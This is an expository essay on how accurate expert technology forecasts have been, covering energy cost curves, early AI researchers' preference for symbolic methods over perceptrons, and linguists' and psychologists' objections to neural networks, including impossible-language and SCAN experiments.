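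Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a tested system existed, was on sale or was in experimental use in any country by 2020. If someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks because the weapon existed by the target year. Fye and colleagues would allow seven and a half years either side of 2020, so they would count the same forecast as a failure because the weapon appeared 15 years early.

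Their method was generous in other ways. They left out statements too vague to assess and didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they consider just as serious a failure. Some forecasts were also modest, such as one that a drone would carry a laser designator. But they treated "might be possible by 2020" as "will exist by 2020", which penalized cautious forecasters.

The differences between kinds of technology are more informative, since the same people scored all the forecasts by the same rule. Forecasts about sensing and information collection averaged 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, while those about weapons fired at visible targets averaged only 0.50. The 38 forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical ones 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than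 others, but they couldn't explain why from their data. The steady trends Albright described are a plausible explanation, though none of these studies tested it directly.

Muehlhauser read all three studies and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central store of data "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and the decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check the results. He also found no convincing baseline. Without one, a result of 14% could be more impressive than one of 76% if the questions were harder.

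One small study that Kott and Perconti describe allows a rough comparison with chance. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur over the next thirty years and that the other nine would not. They got 13 of the 18 right. Someone tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, but 18 questions in one field is a very small sample.

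Muehlhauser doesn't think Tetlock's work settles the matter either. Tetlock asked some questions about events 25 years ahead, but when he published in 2005, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts could be checked yet, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years.

### Wright's law

Energy technology offers a better comparison, because researchers can check both experts' forecasts and simple formulas against the same measured costs. The best-known formula is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under this law, the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Energy researchers call this percentage the learning rate.

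Suppose a device costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20%. At 2,000 units it costs $80, at 4,000 it costs $64, and at 8,000 it costs $51.20. Each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so the savings in dollars shrink, and each doubling requires twice as many extra units as the last. The equation is cost = a·x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and w is about 0.32 for a learning rate of 20%.

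Under Moore's law, in its general form, costs fall by a fixed share each year. The two laws agree if cumulative production grows at a constant rate. In the example above, if cumulative production doubles every two years, Wright's law also implies that costs fall by about 10.6% a year. The laws differ when the growth rate changes. If cumulative production starts to double only every four years, Wright's law implies a fall of about 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still implies 10.6%.

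In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies. They gave each formula only the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what came next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

Forecasters can use a formula like this without explaining why costs fall, but they still have to assume that the learning rate will stay the same. Gambhir (2021) warns that the rate may change as a technology matures, and that shortages of materials or physical limits on performance may stop costs from falling. Wright's law also doesn't help forecast technologies that nobody has produced yet, which are the ones people most often ask experts about.

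### Experts against the cost curves

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts of 2019 technology costs with forecasts from four models, some based on Wright's law and some on Moore's, that used only data available at the time. The experts' forecasts came from expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists in a structured way for a central estimate of a quantity and a range around it. None of the forecasts was for more than ten years ahead. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies studied as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

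The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Well-calibrated ranges of this kind should contain it 90% of the time.

Both the experts and the models overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, they warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. The study covers only six technologies, whose costs are correlated, over a single period.

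The cost of wind power fell faster than both experts and past trends had suggested. In 2015 researchers at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, surveyed 163 of the world's leading wind experts. The laboratory later reported, in *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, that costs by 2019–20 had fallen below the low-cost case to which the experts gave a 10% chance. But the learning rate for onshore wind over those five years was 35–46%, two to four times its historical average, so extrapolating from the earlier trend would also have overestimated costs.

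### Caution or attachment to a theory?

Energy experts erred towards pessimism here, but that could have several causes. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that experts risk getting laughed out of the room if they forecast that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, even though this happened with solar power. An expert who fears for his reputation may state a higher cost than he expects, so a pessimistic forecast need not come from his theory of solar panels.

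Caution about reputation doesn't explain why the experts' ranges were so narrow, because an expert can keep a respectable central estimate and still admit that costs might turn out much lower. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that past reviews often found experts seriously overconfident, with too many actual values falling outside their ranges. Experts' pet theories could cause such overconfidence, but so could a failure to imagine surprises.

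None of these studies separates error caused by a theory from error caused by caution. To do so, researchers would have to record each expert's explanation of why costs fall before asking for a forecast, then check whether people with different explanations made different mistakes. They would also have to allow for the error that everyone shared. If a device ends up costing $50, and an expert forecast $80 while Wright's law gave $65, the expert's theory can account for at most $15 of the $30 error. Energy forecasters are also not always pessimistic, since those in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

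*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the breakthroughs that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* predicted, and comes closest to identifying a theory behind the errors. It describes the forecasts as poor and links them to a belief that new technologies grow out of scientific advances. It infers this link from the magazine's choices, which are weaker evidence than a record of what the forecasters believed. The paper recommends watching for components that are already improving fast, such as computer chips.

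Experts may do better when researchers ask them about the technology itself instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues used in 2024. They had experts rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation had to be customised, then used records from earlier technologies to convert these ratings into learning rates. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with the actual costs.

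## Why did most early AI researchers back symbols over neural networks?

The early history of AI is a better place to look for errors caused by a theory, because the field's leading researchers wrote their theory down, made forecasts while they held it, and dismissed a rival method that later worked.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Most of these researchers believed that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had by then worked on AI together for twenty years, gave this belief its best-known form in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They hypothesized that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

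A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into structures called expressions. It has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate one of the machine's own processes, which the machine can then carry out. In a chess program, one expression might designate the position of a knight and another the procedure for listing a knight's moves. Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any such system could become generally intelligent if it were large enough and suitably organised. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be such a system.

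The hypothesis was satisfying partly because it made thought less mysterious. Newell and Simon recalled the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can search for something without already knowing what it is. They answered that having a problem means having a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. A chess player can recognise checkmate without knowing how to force it, so he generates possible moves and examines them. There are far too many to examine, so intelligence, in their view, consists of choosing well what to try next.

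Researchers could also turn the symbolic approach into programs. They chose a task that seemed to need intelligence, wrote a program to do it, and saw where the program failed. In ten or fifteen years, chess programs went from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs.

Finally, the symbolic approach matched how people described their own thinking. Psychologists asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and Newell and Simon took many of the mechanisms in their General Problem Solver program from the transcripts. This method probably favoured the symbolic theory, because people can explain step by step how they solve a logic puzzle but not how they recognise a face.

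Newell and Simon also counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. They considered two schools of psychology, behaviourism and Gestalt theory, and found both too vague. Their comparison did not include neural networks, although researchers had been building them since the 1950s.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The best-known early neural network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reconstructed its history from documents and interviews. The first machine, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units that each received signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. The connections from the sensors were fixed, so training changed only the weights of the connections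 to the output units. An output unit added up its weighted inputs and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Perceptron researchers proved that their training procedure would find correct weights whenever they existed.

In 1958 Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. In 97 of 100 trials, it correctly classified a square as being on the left or the right. It could not have told squares from triangles of similar size placed at random, because it measured similarity by how much two images overlapped on the grid. *The New York Times* nevertheless reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt later complained about the press coverage, but he had himself forecast that perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

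### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to show what perceptrons could not do, and published their results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. The simplest example of such a task is exclusive-or, in which a unit should fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

Suppose the inputs have weights w₁ and w₂, and the unit fires when its total input is greater than a threshold θ. It has to meet four conditions:

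| Inputs that are on | Correct response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stay off | 0 ≤ θ |
| First only | Fire | w₁ > θ |
| Second only | Fire | w₂ > θ |
| Both | Stay off | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition means that θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least as large as θ, and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no correct weights exist for a training procedure to find. The proof needs all four conditions. For example, with θ at −1.5 and both weights at −1, the unit gets the last three cases right but fires when neither input is on.

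One extra unit solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on and sends the output unit a signal of −2. If both inputs have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the output unit receives 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are.

For larger images, Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't compute parity (whether the number of sensors that are on is odd or even) unless at least one intermediate unit receives signals from every sensor. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity. They also proved that a perceptron whose units each cover only a small patch can't determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but changes at both ends leave them separate. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total simply add.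 Each change alone has to push the total above the threshold, so both together push it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

An ordinary computer can solve both problems with a short program, which made networks look worse than symbolic methods. But people can't solve them at a glance either. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block asked whether anyone could see if a newspaper photograph had an odd or even number of dots. He regarded the simple perceptron as a first step and saw its limits as a reason to study networks with more layers.

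Minsky and Papert had no such proof for those larger networks. They gave only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

Minsky and Papert had some reason to doubt networks with several layers, because nobody had a good way to train them. Training requires working out which connections to change when the network makes a mistake. If every unit either fires or doesn't, a slight change to an early connection usually leaves the output exactly as it was, so testing small changes doesn't show which way to adjust. Backpropagation avoids this by using units whose output varies smoothly. It works backwards from the error to calculate how a slight change to each connection would affect it. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented the method in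 *Nature* in 1986 as an emerging answer to the problem. Minsky and Papert were right to doubt that the perceptron's guarantee of finding correct weights would carry over, since backpropagation has no such guarantee, but they were wrong that networks with more layers would be sterile.

### How the field read the book

Many readers took *Perceptrons* as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, and that the book had stopped them. Papert said in 1988 that AI researchers had used it to show that networks were "universally bad", even though more than half of the book described things perceptrons could do. He retells the popular version of the story as a fairy tale in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

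The book can't have caused the whole decline, because several leading groups had already left the field. Bernard Widrow's group had moved to signal processing, where its methods worked well on antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) gave up neural networks when their funding ran out in 1966, and built Shakey, a robot that planned its actions using symbols. Neither group had been able to train networks with several layers.

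Symbolic research also had more funding. The US Defense Department, mainly through its research agency ARPA, supplied about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, and ARPA concentrated its money in a few centres that worked on symbols. An official at the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt failed to attract the larger sums, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

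*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the official verdict against networks resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution. This explains how a conjecture about larger networks could be mistaken for a theorem. But Olazaran assumes that technical superiority can't explain why one side wins a scientific dispute. His own interviews suggest it was part of the explanation here, since researchers who liked neural networks gave them up because they couldn't get them to work.

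### The forecasts of Simon, Newell and Minsky

The founders of symbolic AI made some of the field's most famous failed forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources. I. J. Good, the mathematician in the last row, was not one of the founders.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958, from a 1957 talk | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967–68 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
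| Simon, 1960, in a book of 1965 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years | 1980–85 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | About 1992–97 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1962 | A machine will take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Did not happen |

The forecasters were about thirty years too early on chess, but they were right about the method. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and judged positions by rules that people had largely written. The forecasters also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, but that prediction is too vague to score.

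Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast. Simon expected humans to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it isn't clear that he was predicting human-level machines. But Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which humans can keep some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. His claim about what machines would be technically able to do was still very strong and turned out to be wrong.

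Another well-known quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI did not predict how fast the field would progress, so the famous optimists may not have been typical. In the earliest survey he knew of, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected this within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. Human-level machines had not arrived by 2022, so the largest group was right. By 1972, however, respondents could already see that some early promises had failed.

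John Pierce of Bell Labs was among the earlier sceptics. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, told Pierce that his general picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce, who said he wasn't an expert on computers, didn't change his mind. When Minsky bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

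### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that people deal with ambiguity and notice what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules, so programs built from such rules would stop improving well short of human ability. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers answered Dreyfus, and those who did often misrepresented his argument.

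Dreyfus was wrong to write in his 1965 report that digital computers could not do certain things, although elsewhere in it he made clear he meant computers programmed with the methods of the time. Taken literally, the broader claim implies that computers could not run the neural networks they run today. Muehlhauser admits he can't know how convincing he would have found the report in 1965, without knowing what happened next.

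In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government, which then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. He blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. With 30 choices at each step, there are 900 sequences of two steps but about 590 trillion sequences of ten. This was a serious problem for symbolic AI. In response, many researchers chose narrower problems, but the field didn't return to neural networks.

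### Expert systems and Cyc

An expert system applies rules taken from specialists in one subject, such as medicine. One such system, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks most of the excitement was about useful products for narrow tasks, so the crash that followed is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash to the special hardware that expert systems needed, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers.

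Cyc was a more direct test of the symbolists' hopes. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to write down the common sense people take for granted, and by 2017 his team had entered 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum judged it to be nowhere near general intelligence. That doesn't strictly refute Newell and Simon, who claimed only that a large enough system could be organised to become intelligent. Forecasts about which route will lead to AI are hard to score partly because a supporter can always say, as with Cyc, that the system needed more rules or better organisation.

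Symbolic tools remain in wide use. In the 1990s companies renamed rule-based automation "business logic", according to Communications of the ACM. OpenAI's robotic hand for solving a Rubik's cube combined neural networks with symbolic AI. Today's language models can also write programs, which other software runs by following explicit rules. The symbolists were therefore right that explicit rules are useful, but recent progress has come mainly from training networks on data.

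### Could neural networks have worked in 1970?

The best defence of the symbolists is that their computers were poorly suited to any other approach. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

A lot of evidence supports the defence that neural networks needed better hardware and more data than early researchers had. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. In 1963 the largest simulated networks had a few thousand units. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and made neural networks dominant in that contest, had 650,000. It also needed graphics chips and more than a million images, which would have been very hard to collect before the Web. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt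 at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that more money might not have helped, because Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period". Special hardware would also have been expensive. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, points out that an ordinary computer reuses the same small set of circuits, while a machine built as a network needs separate circuits for its many connections.

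Limited hardware was only part of the reason. Training a tiny network to compute exclusive-or by backpropagation takes perhaps a few million operations, which a computer doing ten thousand a second could finish within minutes. Researchers in 1970 therefore had enough computing power to find out that networks with several layers could learn, but they lacked the method. Symbolic researchers also had better access to computers, partly because ARPA funded their work. The SRI group didn't get a computer for simulating its networks until 1964.

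The symbolists didn't usually give hardware as their reason either. Minsky said in 1961 that the IBM 704 might be able to match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left work on neural networks out of their influential 1963 collection of AI papers because they thought its progress was "barely discernible".

There were also alternatives to hand-written rules besides neural networks. In the 1970s IBM began building speech recognition systems that learned from large amounts of text how likely one word was to follow another. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech using a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Learning from data was therefore possible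 on the computers of the time, but slow and expensive.

In 1970, a funder who wanted useful programs within ten years was probably right to prefer symbols. This preference would not have justified stopping nearly all research on neural networks, since a small effort would have cost little and might have led to a training method sooner.

### Did the theory mislead them?

The case that the symbolic theory misled researchers about dates is weak. The physical symbol system hypothesis doesn't imply any particular speed of progress, so Simon's twenty-year forecast didn't follow from it. The hypothesis may have encouraged him indirectly. Some early researchers thought chess contained the essence of all intellectual behaviour, which would make progress in chess look like progress towards general intelligence. But Good, who reasoned from the brains of lizards and babies, was just as optimistic, and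 so was Rosenblatt. Researchers also revised their expectations instead of clinging to a theory about dates. By 1970 Good had moved his date to about 1994. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI would take between five and 500 years, and in 1984 AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn their colleagues against inflated expectations.

The dismissal of neural networks is better evidence that experts' theories mislead them. The forecast that larger networks would be sterile was wrong, and in the direction one would expect from believers in symbols. Researchers were also slow to revise it. Neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s, and Minsky reportedly did not regret the chilling effect of *Perceptrons*, his book with Papert, until 1988, after neural networks had revived. It is less certain that the forecast came from a belief in symbols, because Minsky had worked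 on neural networks himself in the 1950s, and he and Papert based their judgement on a close study of perceptrons.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a better forecast from much the same evidence. In 1963 he wrote that modelling the brain's nerve cells was an important line of research with a long-range future, but that he expected no spectacular results for a decade or two without a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. The paper on backpropagation came 23 years later. Shannon was also optimistic about symbolic AI. In the same article he predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming, the method that Newell and Simon used.

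## What did cognitive scientists say neural networks could not do?

When interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, linguists, psychologists and philosophers raised many of the most detailed objections. Most agreed with the physical symbol system hypothesis that thinking means manipulating symbols, but they argued from facts about people, such as how children learn to speak.

Cognitive scientists' objections to neural networks often combine two claims. The first is that networks can't do a certain task, such as forming the past tense of an unfamiliar verb. This is a forecast about whether a particular route will work, and researchers can test it by building the network. The second is that networks don't explain how human minds do the task. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly but reveals little about how a child multiplies, and a network could likewise use language well without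 working like a person. Critics and defenders of networks have both often treated evidence about one claim as if it settled the other.

### Chomsky and the poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus and call the constraints universal grammar.

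The standard example is how English speakers turn statements into questions. A child who hears "the man can swim" and "can the man swim?" could infer a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or one that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "the man who is tall can swim", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "is the man who tall can swim?", while the second gives the correct "can the man who is tall swim?" Chomsky held that children rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is right, yet don't make the first rule's mistake. He concluded that they never consider that rule, because they are born expecting grammar to depend on how words group into phrases.

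The argument implies that a machine without these constraints will choose the wrong rule or need far more language than a child hears. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes tests of the question example on neural networks. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned the wrong rule. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same data with a different training objective, which Futrell and Mahowald consider more realistic, and their networks learned the right rule. A network with no built-in grammar can therefore find the phrase-based rule, though a believer in universal grammar could reply that the choice of objective partly substituted for an innate constraint.

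The argument is consistent with a machine learning grammar from a trillion words, so a fluent chatbot is not a counterexample, although people often present it as one.

### Possible and impossible languages

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) went further in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a newspaper article published a few months after ChatGPT's release. They wrote that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks universal grammar, for example by always putting the word for "not" after the third word of a sentence. They objected that networks learn too much. If networks can learn any language equally well, their success with English doesn't help explain why human languages have the grammar they do.

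The article also made claims about performance, including that a program may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. The words "may well" make this claim hard to score, but it suggests that the writers expected too little of these programs. Futrell and Mahowald describe other critics' harder question of whether a sentence made only of the invented word "glart" and its variants is grammatical. They weren't sure how to answer it themselves, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics intended. They don't generally recommend judging models by single prompts, but they think it is now hard to maintain that the best models don't understand language at all.

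The claim of equal facility had little evidence behind it. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, found that Chomsky and others who made it cited only one experiment, which used an older kind of network. They ran a larger test by training GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, from scratch on English text and on altered copies of it. One copy put the words of each sentence in random order. Another used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so that all ten-word sentences had the same rearrangement. Others reversed sentences, or put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. (The shuffles and reversals actually moved tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.)

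They measured learning by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. Ordinary English had lower perplexity than every shuffled version throughout training. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by shuffles that depended on sentence length. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the differences for the moved markers were very small.

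The models learned the counting rule for the markers, though less well than the natural rule. To find out how, Kallini and colleagues swapped parts of a model's internal state between a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and checked which swaps changed the predicted marker. The models used much the same mechanism for both rules.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the two hardest languages prove little because any learner would struggle with them. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a different shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They argue that the languages models learned almost as easily as English are better evidence, and that these support Chomsky. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 experiment, reply that every impossible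 version was harder than English, which also fits the results.

The linguist Tim Hunter raised a different objection, that the experiment never compared a counting rule with a rule based on phrases. The control language's rule, which puts the marker straight after the verb, is also about position. The test may therefore show only that a distance of zero is easier to learn than a distance of four. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada and colleagues, 2025) also discusses this objection.

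Results from other languages are mixed. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. Each real language was easier to predict than all its shuffled versions, except that swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference in Italian. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder to predict than English shuffled three words at a time, so the model's perplexity doesn't cleanly separate human languages from impossible ones.

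Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, altered each of nine languages in six ways. Models learned the real language more easily than the altered one in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. The researchers split text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and used different training settings, which they acknowledge could have changed the results. If a preference for real languages depends on these details, it is weak evidence that models share people's learning biases.

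Kallini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 prefers English because words that help predict each other are usually close together in English. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented languages of six symbols. In each language, the last few symbols gave no information about the next one, so the model had to look further back. GPT-2 learned all the languages almost perfectly, but took longer when it had to look further back.

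*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity compared with its control.

| Alteration to English | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30% | 15% | 10% |
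| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker moved four words | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the alteration preserves the meaning, which is closer to Chomsky's view than to Kallini's. However, the larger models had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered English. A fluent adult can also learn to read English backwards, but that doesn't show that a baby could acquire backwards English. Among the Qwen models, the gap for the even-odd alteration fell only from 13.3% to 12.1% as size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so much of the difference across the table may come from comparing different model families rather than from size.

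Taken literally, the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is false for the models in several of these studies. It is nearly true for reversals and counting rules, which are closer than random shuffles to what linguists mean by an impossible language. It also isn't clear that people learn possible languages more easily. Musso and colleagues taught people real Italian and an impossible version in 2003, and Futrell and Mahowald say the participants learned both about equally fast and accurately. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain processes the two kinds of language in different regions.

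### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. If thoughts consist of symbols, the explanation is simple, since both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network doesn't need to have such parts, so its designers could train it to represent John loving Mary and leave it unable to represent Mary loving John.

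Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could carry out symbolic operations. They argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the machinery that runs them. Their main claim was therefore about explanation, but other researchers drew a prediction about performance from it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes this prediction as a conjecture that networks can't generalise strongly, and says that many attempts to refute it had been inconclusive.

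The best-known test is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training data include "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, but "jump" only by itself. The network then has to translate commands such as "jump twice", which is easy for a person who knows what "twice" means.

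The networks scored almost perfectly when the researchers split the commands at random between training and testing. They did very badly on the "jump" test and on tests that required longer sequences of actions than they had seen. Lake and Baroni concluded that systematic generalisation was still beyond the best networks, and that this probably helped explain why networks needed so much training data. They contrasted this with a person who learns the invented adjective "daxy" and can immediately use it in any number of sentences.

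Part of the problem was the test. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that "jump" never appeared with another word in the training data, so the networks learned a pattern that was there. People reject that pattern because they have learned from other words that verbs combine freely, but a network that starts with no knowledge has only three other verbs to learn this from. The paper's own network, which processed word order and word meaning separately, did much better than other networks of the same general type.

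In 2023 Lake and Baroni described a network in *Nature* that passed the "jump" test. They had trained a standard network on a long series of small puzzles in which the words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next. It couldn't rely on memorised meanings, so it had to learn to work out new words from a few examples and combine them. It performed about as well as people on puzzles of this kind and made some of the same mistakes, but it still failed when answers had to be longer than those in training. Lake and Baroni had published the best-known evidence against networks and then built one that overcame much of it, which people misled by a pet theory would not do.

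Language models have also done well on SCAN without special training. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-3 solved at least 99% of the commands, including the long ones, when given 14 worked examples and prompted to break each command into smaller parts. But this is a weaker test of generalisation than the original, because the model had already seen "jump" in many sentences. Models that write working programs also have to combine familiar parts in new ways, so the claim that networks can't do this is now very hard to defend.

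Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about explanation is easier to defend. They could say that Lake and Baroni's network is systematic only because its training rewarded systematicity, whereas all people seem to be systematic. But this objection also applies to their own theory, because symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John".

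### The past tense of English

The argument about the past tense was narrower, so researchers could test it more directly. Most English verbs add "-ed", but some, such as "go", are irregular. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. Many psychologists thought that "goed" showed a child discovering a rule and applying it too widely.

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. It had no explicit rule and used the same connections for regular and irregular verbs. During training it went through a stage of making errors like "goed", so it seemed to show that a learner could behave as if it had a rule without having one.

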